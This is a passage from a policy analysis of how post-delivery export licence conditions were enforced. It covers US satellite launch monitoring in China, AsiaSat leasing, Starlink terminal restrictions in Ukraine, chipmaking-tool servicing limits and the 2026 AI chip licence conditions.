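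The same spring, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found a related weakness, Logjam, in another export-grade mode. The flaw was in the design of TLS itself, so even a browser without the FREAK bugs could be at risk. Of the 539,000 secure sites they scanned among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 percent, or about 45,000, still accepted the weak mode.

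Large operators removed the modes easily, while everyone else took longer. About a week after the FREAK announcement, 6.5 percent of servers with trusted certificates were still vulnerable, down from 36.7 percent, apparently largely because a few companies that deliver web pages for many customers changed their settings. Among the million most popular domains, the share had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. Browser makers also released fixes for FREAK, and after Logjam the major browsers began rejecting the short keys, which protected their users even at sites that had not removed the old mode.

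## Which controls on satellites held, and which did not?

Unlike an encryption program, a satellite can't be copied, and once it is in orbit nobody can carry it off to another factory. But its owner can still rent it out, and the people who launch it may learn from the people who built it. American officials have tried to control satellites at the launch site, in the leasing of capacity (a share of what a satellite can transmit), in the sale of pictures taken from orbit, and through ground equipment that needs a satellite's signal. These four kinds of control had very different results, though debates about satellite exports tend to treat them as one.

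### Guards at the launch site

In 1988 the United States agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. The space shuttle Challenger had exploded two years earlier, and American launch companies were struggling to meet demand. Officials worried more about the rocket than the satellite, because satellite launchers and long-range missiles share most of their technology, including engines, guidance and the mechanisms that separate the stages. *China* (Kan, 2003), a report by the research service of the US Congress, explains that China had derived its Long March launchers from its ballistic missiles. Anything American engineers taught the launch team about reliability might therefore also improve China's missiles.

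The United States signed agreements on safeguards with China and later with Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. They limited the technical data that American companies could share, required guards on the satellite around the clock, and gave Americans the right to monitor meetings and launch operations. Officials then wrote the terms into export licences as five conditions:

- limits on the technical data the exporter could release;
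- no unsupervised access to the satellite for foreign staff;
- monitors from the Defense Department;
- a plan for protecting the technology, which the US government had to approve;
- strict compliance with the agreement with the launching country.

GAO's *Some Controls Over Missile-Related Technology Exports To China Are Weak* (1995) found that only the satellite controls seemed strict enough "to reduce risk to a minimum". Defense Department staff watched the equipment continuously while it was in China, and they took part in five launch campaigns between December 1989 and January 1993. In roughly the same period, American officials completed only one ordinary post-shipment check there.

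The satellite was much easier to supervise than a machine tool. It stayed in China for a short time, at a known site, with its maker's staff beside it. The Chinese launch company had a strong reason to accept the monitors, since it would lose the business without them. Supervision could end at lift-off, because nobody on the ground could then open the satellite and study it.

The monitors did not attend every launch, however. In 1992 the Commerce Department began to share the licensing of commercial satellites with the State Department, but the Defense Department had tied its monitoring to State's licences. In 1999 GAO counted 43 licensed launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine since 1989. Eight of the licences, all issued by Commerce between 1994 and 1997, did not require monitors or a protection plan, or explicitly require compliance with the safeguards agreement. Monitors attended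 three of those eight campaigns anyway, and a fourth never reached launch. GAO's earlier praise appeared in April 1995, three months after one of the unmonitored launches, though its auditors had finished their work the previous October.

Kan identifies three unmonitored launches in China, in January 1995, July 1996 and August 1996, all of satellites built by the American company Hughes. The head of the Defense Department agency responsible for monitoring told the Senate that he knew of no transfer from these launches that had helped China's missiles. His testimony is only mildly reassuring, because with no monitor present he had few ways of finding out. Having a monitor present was not always enough either. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who had watched launches in China, said that Hughes employees were often careless about what they discussed with their hosts, and that his superiors did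 not respond to his reports.

### What engineers passed on after the crashes

The transfers that caused the most concern happened after rockets failed. On 26 January 1995, a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a Hughes satellite. Hughes investigated until August, and a single licensing officer at the Commerce Department cleared its written report for release to the Chinese without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

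Accounts of that investigation conflict. A senior Commerce official testified that Hughes had done the analysis without Chinese participation. The Defense Department later reviewed the documents and described close joint work, including meetings in China. It found that Hughes had shown Chinese engineers how to improve their calculations of how the rocket and satellite load each other in flight, and had pointed out serious flaws in how they modelled the force of the air on the nose section. The department thought this might help China's missiles but probably did not alter the military balance. Hughes denied helping the missile programme and pointed out that Commerce had approved the report. The Defense account is more credible on what the two sides discussed, because it rests on the documents, but not on how much those discussions mattered.

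A second rocket, carrying the Intelsat-708 satellite built by the American company Loral, exploded on 15 February 1996. Chinese investigators blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance unit. Insurers would not rely on that finding alone, so Loral chaired a committee of satellite companies, including Hughes, to review it. Four Chinese representatives came to the first meeting, in California, and 22 came to the second, in Beijing a week later. The committee interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, sometimes in hotel rooms, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis.

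No American monitor attended the review, because Loral believed it needed no licence. The review committee sent its report to the Chinese before asking the State Department. Loral notified the government in May 1996, saying that its executives had only just found out.

Loral maintained that its committee had only agreed with the Chinese diagnosis and had passed on no significant technology. A classified Defense Department study of May 1997 reportedly concluded that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no proliferation concerns. China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002, after failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996. American advice and the launch company's own repairs may both have contributed to that run, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

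The guards at the launch site could not have stopped the engineers from giving China advice about the rocket after the satellites were destroyed. The conditions on data covered such advice in principle, but the engineers had a commercial reason to want the rocket fixed, and nobody from the government was present when they gave it.

The penalties took years. In January 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and to spend at least $6 million on compliance, without admitting the charges. That December the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations, some of which arose from the Loral review. They agreed to a $32 million civil penalty in early 2003, eight years after the Apstar-2 explosion. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without bringing charges.

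Congress acted before the enforcement agencies did. In October 1998 it returned the licensing of all commercial communications satellites to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999, and the Defense Department set up a dedicated monitoring organisation. The licence for Loral's next Chinese launch required a separate licence for any investigation of a failure. GAO expected clearer responsibilities to help, but warned that the Defense Department might struggle to hire and keep enough qualified monitors.

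The new system saw little use in China. Chinese rockets launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and Kan's report in October 2003, and American sanctions over missile sales had banned satellite exports to China since September 2001. In 2012, the administration hoped to relax other satellite controls, but a summary published by the White House listed launch-failure analysis among the services that still needed special controls. The administration also favoured a law allowing officials to apply those controls more flexibly.

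### Renting what one may not buy

In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese security bodies had been using American-built satellites that they could not legally have bought. *China Exploits Fleet of U.S. Satellites to Strengthen Police and Military Power* (Spegele and O'Keeffe, 2019) traced the use of capacity sold by AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company that had put nine American-built satellites into orbit. Citic, a Chinese state conglomerate, and Carlyle, an American investment firm, jointly controlled AsiaSat. Because US export rules treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China, AsiaSat could buy satellites that a mainland company could not.

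Much of the evidence came from Citic's Chinese-language publicity. Citic said AsiaSat's satellites had kept the authorities in contact while they put down unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang in 2008 and 2009. In 2011 one of its managers listed China's main spy agency and the military among the users of its emergency capacity. From 2013 a state telecoms company used AsiaSat 4 to bring mobile internet to the Spratly Islands, where China was building military installations in disputed waters. Ministry of Public Security records also showed that police relied on AsiaSat 4 and AsiaSat 5 for live video from the field.

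None of this obviously broke an export rule. The rules apply to the movement of an item or the technology behind it, and a bandwidth lease moves neither. The satellite stays in orbit under the same owner, and the customer relays signals through it without learning how to build one. A Commerce spokesman told the newspaper that the department regulated satellite exports but not the use of bandwidth. Renting time on AI chips in another country raises much the same problem, because the user gets the computing without receiving a chip.

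American officials reviewed who owned AsiaSat but had no equivalent check when a new customer started using its satellites. In 2007, a deal that would have raised Citic's stake from 34 to 50 percent was subject to review under the munitions rules (Satellite Today, 2007), even though the satellites would have kept doing the same work.

A condition on users would have been hard to enforce through AsiaSat's customer records. The company said that China's military was not a direct customer but had used capacity that telecoms operators first bought for disaster relief, so its customer list would have shown a telecoms operator instead of the military. AsiaSat also said that it could not go back and monitor what its satellites had carried. Boeing, which had taken over Hughes's contract for AsiaSat 4, said that the maker could not monitor each user and was not legally required to.

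AsiaSat had more control, since it decided whom to serve. In 2019 it declined to renew its service for Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, two broadcasters funded by the US government. Its chief executive said the reasons were purely commercial. AsiaSat, which was half controlled by the Chinese state, could refuse customers after launch, and the United States had reserved no such power.

Some specialists thought the leasing of bandwidth needed no fix. Breaking Defense's *SATCOM Experts* (2019) quoted Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, who called the leasing "a deliberate feature of U.S. trade policy". Weeden regarded bandwidth as a commodity, and an industry representative compared the trade with selling soybeans that Chinese soldiers might eat. Boeing said that four administrations had approved the licences so that AsiaSat could serve Asia, including China.

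That is a good answer to the charge that AsiaSat evaded the law, but it is less convincing on the risk. Soybeans are easy to replace, whereas the newspaper's sources described communications on remote islands as a lasting difficulty for the troops there. Some defence officials who supported the sales had also assumed that China would use the satellites for harmless purposes such as sports broadcasts.

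Bennet (2019), a Democratic senator, drafted an amendment that would have required Commerce to assess a licence condition barring the sale of satellites to, or their use by, companies whose real owners were in China or certain other countries. Commerce would also have had to assess how much the condition would harm American manufacturers and whether BIS had the staff to trace the owners. The defence bill that the Senate passed that December ordered a similar study, as Spegele and O'Keeffe reported, but did not itself restrict leasing. By then AsiaSat had left the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it published less about its business.

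A satellite's maker can still withhold it before launch. Boeing had contracted to build Silkwave-1 for an American firm, which would have leased the capacity to a Hong Kong company that planned to make Beidou, China's rival to GPS, more precise. Boeing and the Hong Kong company's founder both said that US officials had approved the arrangement. Boeing told a newspaper it had put the deal on hold, an option it would not have had if the satellite had already been in orbit.

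### Pictures that Washington wants withheld

Imaging satellites are different because American companies both build and operate them. A company needs a federal licence to operate one, and the licence still binds it after launch. The government can order the company to limit what it photographs or sells when national security requires it, a power often called shutter control. The condition therefore applies to a domestic company that is still delivering its product every day.

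In practice, the US government has often had softer ways to restrict access to satellite images than changing a licence. It buys many commercial images and shares some of them with allies. In March 2025, during a dispute with Ukraine's president, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to the system it used to share them, which included images from the American company Maxar. It restored access later that month. The government didn't need to change any licence because it was only withholding images it had bought.

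The restrictions of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, went further because they also affected journalists and researchers who paid for their own pictures. In the New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger describes a blackout of high-quality images of the Middle East for much of the year. He could previously buy these images from several American companies. The restrictions were not constant. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet Labs, a large operator, was restoring its Middle East images. But at the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were holding back pictures of the war at Washington's request.

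Two motives have been suggested. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), an Israeli news report, administration officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using such images to aim precisely at American bases. Critics suspect that the government also wants to hide the damage from its own strikes, as the headline of Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) alleges. Both could be true, because the same image can help a missile crew aim and a reporter document damage.

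These accounts mostly describe pressure and requests, not formal orders under a licence. Ballinger says companies comply because the American government is their biggest customer. If that is right, the episode is better evidence of a buyer's influence than of the effect of a licence condition. A company with mainly private customers might have demanded a written order, which it could then have challenged.

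The restrictions worked on the companies they covered, but other countries also have imaging satellites. Chinese operators need no American licence and have no reason to do Washington favours. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima describes a Chinese company, MizarVision, which claimed to have tracked American aircraft carriers, stealth fighters and bombers by running AI over satellite data. The Pentagon has said that Chinese commercial satellite firms had business exchanges with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Journal could not establish whether Iran was using Chinese images to guide its operations, but if it was, the American limits hindered reporters more than Iranian gunners.

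### Terminals that need a live service

The American company SpaceX keeps much more control over the equipment delivered for Starlink, its satellite internet service. A Starlink user needs a terminal, a small dish that exchanges signals with the company's satellites. A smuggled terminal doesn't work unless SpaceX's network accepts it.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine used the terminals, although SpaceX did not sell them to Russia's army. Refusing service by location was of limited use because the front line kept moving, and blocking an area would also have cut off Ukrainians fighting there. Blocking individual terminals required first working out which ones were in Russian hands.

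In early February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began requiring terminals in Ukraine to be on an approval list to get service. The Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян* reported, citing the defence ministry, that the first batch of listed terminals was working and that the Russian ones were blocked. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said officials updated the list once a day.

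This is probably the clearest case in the satellite record of a seller stopping diverted equipment remotely, without having to find it. But the method has weak points. Honest owners lose service until officials verify them. Because the list is updated once a day, a terminal that Russian soldiers capture may keep working for hours after its owner reports the loss. The list also depends on accurate registration, so a terminal that a Ukrainian registers and then sells would stay on it until someone noticed.

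Eight months later Ukraine's own forces lost service. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukrainian accounts without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). President Trump's administration was then in a dispute with President Zelensky. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, and Serhii Sternenko, a former adviser to the defence minister, were among the first to report the restrictions, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026).

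The restriction depended on speed, so it would not have affected a stationary terminal in a trench or command post. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones first lost their connection when they flew faster than 160 kilometres an hour, which caused several operations to fail. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again the day after.

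Speed is a workable but crude proxy for how a terminal is being used. Few terminals other than those on aircraft and drones move that fast, but a network cannot tell from speed whether a drone is carrying explosives or looking for wounded soldiers. A limit of 60 to 80 would also cut off a terminal on a truck driving along a good road.

The dispute was still unresolved at the end of the month, according to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026). Ukraine had already treated the service area as something to negotiate with Washington. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, the president says the defence ministry asked for American approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russia.

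In February the control kept the terminals away from the Russian army, roughly as a licensing officer would have wanted. In October the same control imposed a new limit on an approved user in the middle of a war, within hours and without a hearing. Governments that depend on such equipment will probably notice, and Ukrainian commentators were soon discussing alternatives. The restriction had such an immediate effect because no replacement on the same scale was ready.

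### What the controls cost American makers

American manufacturers complained mostly about the 1998 law, which put ordinary communications satellites under the same rules as weapons. Congressman Don Manzullo, quoted by Connectivity Business, said American companies had 75 percent of the world satellite manufacturing market before 1999 and averaged 44 percent over the next ten years. He blamed Congress for overreacting. A 2014 Commerce Department study cited by Breaking Defense estimated lost sales opportunities at between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012.

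The fall in market share is evidence of the law's effect, but the law cannot explain all of it. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, and European makers had become stronger competitors. The market is also so small that a few contracts can move the figures, since each order accounts for five percentage points in a year with 20 orders worldwide. The sanctions on China would have blocked some sales whichever department issued the licences. The estimate of lost sales is uncertain because it depends on judging which customers would have bought American satellites under easier rules.

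The controls had their clearest effect on satellite design. Under ordinary dual-use rules, a foreign product bound for most countries is exempt from US control if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. Space items going to China get no such allowance, according to 2019 testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on relations with China. A single American component brought a European satellite under US rules, so a manufacturer that wanted to use a Chinese rocket had to remove every American component.

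Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, offered satellites without controlled American parts. On 7 October 2011 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, W3C, for the French operator Eutelsat. The rules had kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but Chinese launch companies still had Western customers, and American parts makers lost the orders. The United States also had no right to send monitors to such a launch.

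The U.S. Departments of Defense and State (2012) told Congress that communications satellites without classified components were not critical to national security and belonged under the looser dual-use rules. Congress agreed, and most of these satellites returned to Commerce Department control. The near-total embargo on space exports to China remained, so European makers still had a reason to leave American parts out of any satellite that might fly on a Chinese rocket.

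## Which kinds of condition stayed enforceable, and why?

American officials could guard a satellite on the launch pad but had no say over who rented its capacity later. Since control over the same product could vary this much, it is more useful to compare cases by what each condition tried to restrict than by product. A few of the controls in the table never appeared in a licence. SpaceX's list of approved terminals, for example, was an arrangement with Ukraine's government, but it restricted who could use the service, as a licence condition might.

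| What the condition restricts | Cases | What kept it enforceable | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product, fixed before shipment | 40-bit encryption; the slower Cray for India's weather centre | Officials approved the product before anyone abroad had it | Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption; Indian engineers built the Param |
| Place | CATIC's machine tools; Japanese relocation locks; American satellites at Chinese launch sites | The maker's unlock codes; guards beside the satellite until lift-off | CATIC sent its crates elsewhere; machines from a maker that fits locks still reached Russia |
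| User | Strong encryption for approved bank servers; Starlink terminals in Ukraine; AsiaSat's capacity | Certificate issuers and SpaceX chose whom to serve | A free tool switched on strong encryption for every site; Washington had no veto over AsiaSat's customers |
| Purpose | India's weather Cray; CATIC's machine tools | Guards and usage logs, for a few years | Logs could not separate weather research from weapons research; CATIC sent tools to a missile maker |
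| Resale | Japanese written assurances | Owners' need for repairs and future purchases | Owners often moved or sold machines without asking |
| Reporting by the seller | McDonnell Douglas's inspections; encryption sales reports | US courts could punish the seller, which already had most of the information | Loral's committee sent its crash report to China before asking; encryption reports omit free downloads |
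| Continuing service | Starlink terminals; chipmaking machines | The equipment stops or deteriorates without its supplier | Other countries' suppliers kept working; buyers built up stocks |

Limits fixed before shipment were the hardest to break, because the buyer usually had no more powerful hardware to misuse, but they failed when buyers found another source. Conditions on what the hardware could be used for were the least enforceable. The best evidence that one worked, the refusal at India's weather centre, is weak because the engineers had asked openly. Conditions on place, user and resale held in some cases and failed in others.

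Some conditions may have stayed enforceable because the seller or its staff stayed with the equipment, because the items were few and large, because a court had power over whoever had to obey, or because the buyer still needed something from the seller.

### Staff on the spot

American monitors at the Chinese launch sites have the best record of in-person supervision. Another example is India's Cray weather supercomputer, which Americans guarded for about five years.

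But a seller's staff can be present without enforcing anything. Hughes and Loral engineers gave the advice on China's rocket, and McDonnell Douglas, after reporting CATIC's diversion, asked to leave six machines at the military factory. Unlike the launch-site monitors, who worked for the Defense Department, these people worked for companies that wanted to keep a customer.

On-site presence also doesn't explain why relocation locks, short encryption keys and the Starlink list worked, since all three operated at a distance.

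### Few and large items

Large items should be easier to find, and having few of them makes inspection affordable. Growth in the number of supercomputers did help to end the visits to them. But CATIC diverted machine tools that were both large and few, and although AsiaSat's satellites were in known orbits, knowing their positions did not identify the customers.

Access mattered more than size in the supercomputer checks of 1997 and 1998. American officials checked most of the computers in Russia but almost none in China, which refused most visits. Size doesn't easily explain the Starlink case either. The terminals are small, plentiful and easy to carry across a front line, yet SpaceX blocked the Russian ones without finding them.

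### Within reach of a court

The threat of punishment explains why American companies file encryption reports and why they usually stop a sale when BIS tells them to. It explains less well what they do when a sale is doubtful and the customer is valuable. McDonnell Douglas, Hughes and Loral took the risk even though they all had a great deal to lose in an American court.

Miller & Chevalier describe a more recent case. Cadence Design Systems, an American chip-design software company, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million in 2025. Its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was already on the Entity List, and BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know this. The threat of a penalty did not prevent the sales, and the penalty fell on the seller.

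The explanation also fails in the opposite direction. CATIC moved the six machines out of the military factory, even though no American court could easily have compelled it to. The Chinese institute that received a diverted Sun computer also gave it up, for reasons nobody has explained.

### A buyer who still needs something

Continuing dependence fits more of the cases where conditions stayed enforceable than the other explanations do. CATIC still wanted American machines and licences. Russian soldiers needed SpaceX's network for every message. Owners of Japanese machine tools need unlock codes, repairs and permission to buy more.

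A buyer's dependence on the supplier does not always keep a condition enforceable. The Chinese police depended on AsiaSat's signal as completely as any Starlink user depends on Starlink's, but AsiaSat controlled the service and had no reason to refuse them. Dependence can also end, as it did when Indian engineers built the Param supercomputer. And it can be too weak to matter for years, since a solid machine tool may keep cutting metal long after its maker stops supporting it.

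A buyer's need for continuing support helps a government enforce a licence condition only if the government can direct the supplier and the buyer can't wait or get support elsewhere. Chipmaking equipment is a good test of this because few machines need more support after delivery.

### How far chip plants rely on the toolmakers

Five companies make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation of their sales to China by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Their machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light (lithography), cut material away (etching), add thin layers (deposition) and measure the results.

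TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that installed machines need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers. They need this upkeep because their tolerances are tight. In a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine, which patterns most layers of a modern chip, the silicon and the pattern plate must stay aligned to within a few nanometres while both move at high speed. A badly adjusted machine may still run, but more of its chips will be faulty. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that plants cannot keep their production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers.

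Some of this servicing can be done without the maker. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in March 2024 that there was no point in restricting routine servicing that Chinese firms could do themselves. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS was instead pressing allies to stop servicing certain key components, which Estevez would not name.

### The servicing limits of October 2022

The United States already restricted many sales of chipmaking machines, and in October 2022 it extended its controls to the help people could give. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required any "U.S. person" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. Support included shipping a foreign-made item that US export rules did not otherwise cover,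 arranging its shipment, or servicing it. BIS said it would normally refuse the licence, but would judge applications for plants owned by American or certain allied companies case by case.

An American engineer who repaired a Dutch machine in Wuhan could break US law even if the machine was outside US control. The rule applied to the engineer, whom a US court could reach, and not to the plant.

American companies obeyed quickly. Within about a week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Applied Materials said the new regulations would cost it about $400 million in sales that quarter. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that ASML told its employees in the United States not to service customers in China.

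McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that American companies stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies largely kept working, including at plants run by Huawei and by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's most advanced plant kept producing, expanded capacity and raised the share of its chips that worked. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

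McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing, and that its advanced production would decline if allied engineers left. McGuire was arguing for tighter controls, and nobody has tested the prediction. Experience since 2022 provides firmer evidence for the narrower claim that losing American engineers alone did not stop the plants.

Congress has considered closing the gap by law. The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The US may be able to impose the ban anyway, since ASML's machines contain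 American technology, but the Dutch would bear much of the cost.

### Three plants lose their standing approval

The United States has more direct influence over South Korean-owned plants in China. At first it exempted them from the 2022 restrictions. In 2023 it made the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", a status BIS created in 2007. BIS and other agencies vet a named plant once and approve a list of items. Suppliers can then ship those items without applying for a licence each time.

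The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three plants from the list of validated end users from 31 December 2025. All three were Korean-owned, including a plant in Dalian that was still listed under Intel, which had sold it to SK Hynix. The bureau expected the change to lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. It did not accuse any of the plants of breaking a condition, and the Commerce Department called the approvals a "Biden-era loophole".

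Supplies continued because the US government granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences covering 2026 the day before the earlier approvals lapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. These licences limit quantities and last a year, so the companies have to reapply annually. Encryption exporters faced a similar requirement in the late 1990s, when officials reviewed their progress every six months. Unlike foreign customers, who could refuse American encryption, the Korean companies' plants had already installed American machines.

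Washington soon had a chance to use this influence. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials had held up licences for machines to expand production at Dalian. SK Hynix's American subsidiary planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York, and argued that a larger Dalian plant would help pay for them. The company was also negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed to keep Dalian running in 2027.

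The line between maintaining a plant and upgrading it seems negotiable. A senior Commerce official told SK Hynix in late October that the US did not want to send China more tools for upgrades or expansion. The same month, Samsung said it was modernising its Chinese plant in close contact with Washington, according to *Reuters* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of another Reuters report.

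Annual renewal lets officials respond to a breach within months and without a trial. It also means that a plant that has done nothing wrong can lose supplies because trade policy has changed. Buyers who expect this have less reason to comply and more reason to find another supplier.

### Stocks, repairers and local suppliers

Chinese plants started preparing before the rules took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that YMTC tried to buy every machine and spare part it could from its American suppliers, though nobody confirmed how much it obtained. Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66 percent in two years. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's DUV immersion machines that year, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire calls this stockpiling, though some of it was ordinary expansion.

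A plant with a stock of parts can keep its machines running for a time without new deliveries. If it has twenty machines of one type, and each wears out a critical component every two years, it uses ten components a year. A stock of thirty will last three years, and longer if it strips some machines to repair others. The plant can't stockpile an engineer's experience or next year's software. Buying more lithography machines also adds equipment that depends on ASML.

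Much less is known about independent repair firms. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese plants will turn to them if servicing limits tighten, but the precision parts in the most advanced machines would make such repairs difficult.

The evidence on local suppliers is better. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that four of them could take 25 to 30 percent in 2026. Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography.

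Three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC for their plants in China, in case Washington restricted servicing as well as sales. Samsung denied testing them for its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment. Two of the sources dated the tests to about 2024, a year before the US withdrew the standing approvals. If the sources are right, uncertainty was enough to make a dependent buyer look for alternatives. Wang (2026) found in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were increasing their spending on equipment in China through 2027, while they could still get Western machines.

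Researchers disagree about how much of this shift the controls caused. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argues that broad American restrictions greatly accelerated China's move away from American machines. Applied Materials, which loses sales under those restrictions, helped to fund the study. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also published by the Washington research institute CSIS, replies that China's ambition to make its own machines is much older than the controls. A 2015 Chinese planning document called for domestically made DUV immersion machines by 2025, a target China missed. The government would probably have backed local toolmakers anyway, but it is hard to see why a Korean company would have tested their machines if its usual supply had not been threatened.

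### What the record leaves out

Nobody can count the breaches that went unnoticed, and this distorts the comparison between types of condition. Suppose buyers break conditions on place and on purpose equally often, in ten of every hundred sales. If officials discover six of the place breaches but only one of the purpose breaches, the purpose condition appears to be broken one-sixth as often. Conditions on purpose did badly in the table even with this advantage, so their true record is probably worse.

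Scandals also leave more records than compliance does. The case of CATIC's machine tools led to an audit, a criminal prosecution and several settlements, whereas a lathe that stayed in its licensed workshop for thirty years left no record for historians. The known cases may therefore make licence conditions in general look weaker than they are.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because its auditors, inspectors general and courts publish what went wrong. The main exception is Japan, where much of the information comes from industry bodies that wanted lighter rules. The European evidence mostly concerns companies under American pressure. China and Russia also export sensitive equipment, but there is little public evidence on whether their buyers keep to the terms.

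The four explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. At the Chinese launch sites, American monitors were present, the satellites were few and large, a court could punish the exporter, and the launch company needed the business. Any one of these might have been enough. Continuing dependence is also too easy to credit after a buyer has cooperated, since almost every buyer wants something from its supplier. A better test would be to predict which buyers will comply before anyone checks. SK Hynix's 2027 licence will not provide that test, because no public evidence suggests that the company broke the terms of its last one.

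## What do AI chip licences require after delivery?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and BIS normally refuses licences for the best chips. In January 2026, BIS made an exception for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation or more behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter must certify to have an application judged on its merits.

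The exception began when President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS changed much of its chip policy that November, but this rule was not among the changes it announced.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and sets a second limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory.

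| Condition | When it is settled | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| An independent American laboratory tests chips from every shipment | Before shipment | A second test of the same batch |
| The total sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received | At application | The exporter's sales records |
| Exports do not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them | Before shipment | Order books; complaints from American customers |
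| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, on site or remotely | Must stay true | Tips, intelligence or the buyer's customer records |
| The buyer screens remote customers and gives the exporter a list of certain foreign ones | List at application; screening must continue | Billing records that do not match the list; an undercover attempt to rent |
| A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users | Must stay true | The model in use elsewhere, with proof of where it was trained |
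| The buyer keeps the site physically secure | Must stay true | A visit |
| No resale or transfer without a further licence | Must stay true | A count of chips by serial number |

### What the exporter settles before shipment

The laboratory test is the strictest of the conditions. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample, but it selects the sample itself, so the exporter cannot choose which chips are tested. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated, and the buyer cannot turn an H200 into a faster chip later.

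The test also has a purpose unrelated to security, which is to let the US government collect its 25 percent by sending the chips through an American laboratory. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that finished chips could otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China.

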